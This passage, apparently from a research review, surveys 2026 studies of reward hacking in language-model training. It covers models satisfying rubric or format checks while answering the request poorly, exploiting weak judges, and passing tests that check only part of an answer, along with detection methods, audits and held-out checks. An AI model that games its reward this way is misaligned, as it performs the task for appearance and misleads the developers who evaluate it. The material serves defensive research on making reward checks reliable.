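Judges can also become less reliable during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for meeting rubric criteria on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger judges review the training judge's verdicts. With a weak training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On a separate medical benchmark, performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of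 its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With a stronger training judge, the reviewers rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, with no upward trend.

### Meeting the constraint without answering the request

Even a check with no false passes can reward poor responses, because a constraint covers only part of what the user wants. IFBench, like IFEval, scores only the constraints. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked three strong judges to rate from 1 to 10 how well models answered the requests themselves. On one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned five numbers and almost nothing else. That response earned full credit on IFBench but 2.00 for quality.

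Frontier models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. Part of this may be unavoidable, since an odd constraint can make even a good answer seem strange to a judge who compares it with the request alone. The effect of training is clearer because Yoon and colleagues compared the same models on the same prompts before and after training.

Researchers trained five set-ups of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the constraint checks as the reward. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where a model went from failing the check to passing it, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it passed both before and after training. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would have reported an 18-point improvement in following instructions.

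The responses that passed in this experiment may really have met their constraints. A stricter check of the same constraints would not have helped. The reward also has to reflect whether the response answers the request.

Yoon and colleagues estimate this from how likely the original model would be to write the response given only the request. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The likelihoods of these two answers, given only the request, set a lower and an upper limit. In training, a response that satisfies at least one constraint receives the check's ordinary reward plus a small bonus if its likelihood falls between the limits, only the ordinary reward if it falls below the lower limit, and nothing if it falls above the upper limit.

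The upper limit is needed because highly predictable text can be useless. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, one model, Qwen3-1.7B, began to write long, repetitive responses. The table gives the results for that model.

| Reward used in training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 4.0 | 485 |
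| Check alone | 41.4% | 2.2 | 152 |
| Check plus a direct bonus for likelihood | 36.8% | 1.9 | 1,677 |
| Check plus a bonus between the limits | 28.8% | 4.0 | 550 |

Across the five set-ups, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% under the reward with limits, and quality stayed at 4.6. This was about 43% of the gain from the check alone, without the loss of quality. Holding the model closer to its original behaviour worked less well. When this restored Qwen3-1.7B's quality, constraint satisfaction had risen by less than one point.

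*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in training on IFTrain, a set of prompts published with IFBench whose reward checks only wording and format. This training barely raised scores on the paper's own document-drafting benchmark, and it often pushed models to meet the constraints at the expense of the main task. Training was much less prone to this problem when the reward covered content, such as the points a section must discuss, and a judge assessed it. Under that reward, a response that meets every formatting constraint but has little substance earns almost nothing.

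### A case where leaky tests did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a more benign result from an experiment whose design and success criteria were fixed in advance. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. The reward came either from the original tests, about three per problem, or from a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang did five training runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

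The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. When Zhang scored both versions on new problems with the larger test sets, they differed by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set beforehand. The leaky original tests had inflated the training score without measurably reducing what the model learned.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set. Only about 48% were wrong, with an interval of 36% to 60%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Treating every failure on the larger set as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the count of false passes.

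The different kinds of error probably explain much of why these results differ from those of Egashira and colleagues. In their experiments, a single habit could earn a false pass on every problem, whereas in Zhang's, a wrong program usually passed only on its own problem. Zhang's untrained model also already produced many of the same wrong outputs. The share of false passes did not grow, even in 800-step runs with two other small models, although one of those tests could have missed a moderate rise. Larger models, longer training or harder tasks may give different results.

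A test that took little compute showed, before training, which problems were likely to produce false passes. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and flagged problems where a program passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Of the programs later rewarded on flagged problems, 45.9% were apparent false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test sets would remove about half of the apparent false passes.

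### What the check's own verdicts cannot reveal

Zhang could detect the inflated reward only because there was a second set of tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that some such outside information is necessary in general. They compare a situation where every response that passes is correct with one where some of the passes are wrong. The check gives identical verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same records. An alarm based on those records would therefore go off equally often with or without false passes.

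Even when some passes are known to be false, the records can't show which ones, because the same records fit different answers. An adjustment based only on the records also can't guarantee fewer false passes without reducing correct responses. If it suppresses the wrong responses in one situation, it would suppress the right ones in another situation with the same records but with the right and wrong responses swapped.

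The proof assumes a fixed check with no false fails and no other evidence about correctness. Other evidence can still be useful. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely a model's ordinary responses resembled those it gave when it could see the rubric. In all four of their training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. But they needed those judges to establish that the measure worked, and it may not work elsewhere.

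Moya and colleagues also tested the effect of audits, in which a trusted source labels some of the responses that pass the check. A small language model had to replace a series of digits, but the check covered only the last two. After training against the check alone, 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also penalized the wrong answers found by auditing every pass, 97.2% of responses were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the passes worked almost as well, at 95.2%. The task was artificial and wrong passes were common from the start, so a real application might need a different amount of auditing.

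### A separate check and a new error rate

A developer should reserve at least one check for evaluation and keep it out of training and selection. This check should differ in substance from the training check, because two copies of the same rule share every error. A held-out set of tests, a judge from another model family or a sample of human labels is more likely to expose those errors. *SpecBench* (2026) separates the tests that coding agents can see from hidden ones. Across 30 programming tasks, high scores on the visible tests could substantially overstate how well the programs met their specifications, especially on longer tasks.

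The separate check can also monitor training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from another family every 20 steps. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. If developers use the second judge to choose the best version of the model, they are selecting against it too, so the published result needs fresh labels or a check not used in training or selection.

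The evaluator then has to measure α again on the optimised model's responses. Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol includes the error rates at both the start and the end of training. Switching to a different model can change α just as much, even without any training. In Iyengar's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the false-pass rate of the same tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger one.

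For checks that return a score, a new threshold may be enough. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 scoring models Iyengar examined passed more of a stronger model's wrong answers than of a weaker one's. Resetting the threshold for each model so that 90% of correct answers passed reduced that number to 9.

The digit experiment shows that using an old α can make the estimated success rate badly wrong. Its starting examples were 30% correct, 30% wrong but accepted and 40% rejected, so α was about 43% if the model reproduced that mix. With this value, the Rogan–Gladen correction converts the final pass rate of 99.4% to an estimated success rate of 99%, but the true rate was 2.2%. By then α had risen to more than 99%, and labelling even a few dozen of the passes would have revealed the error.
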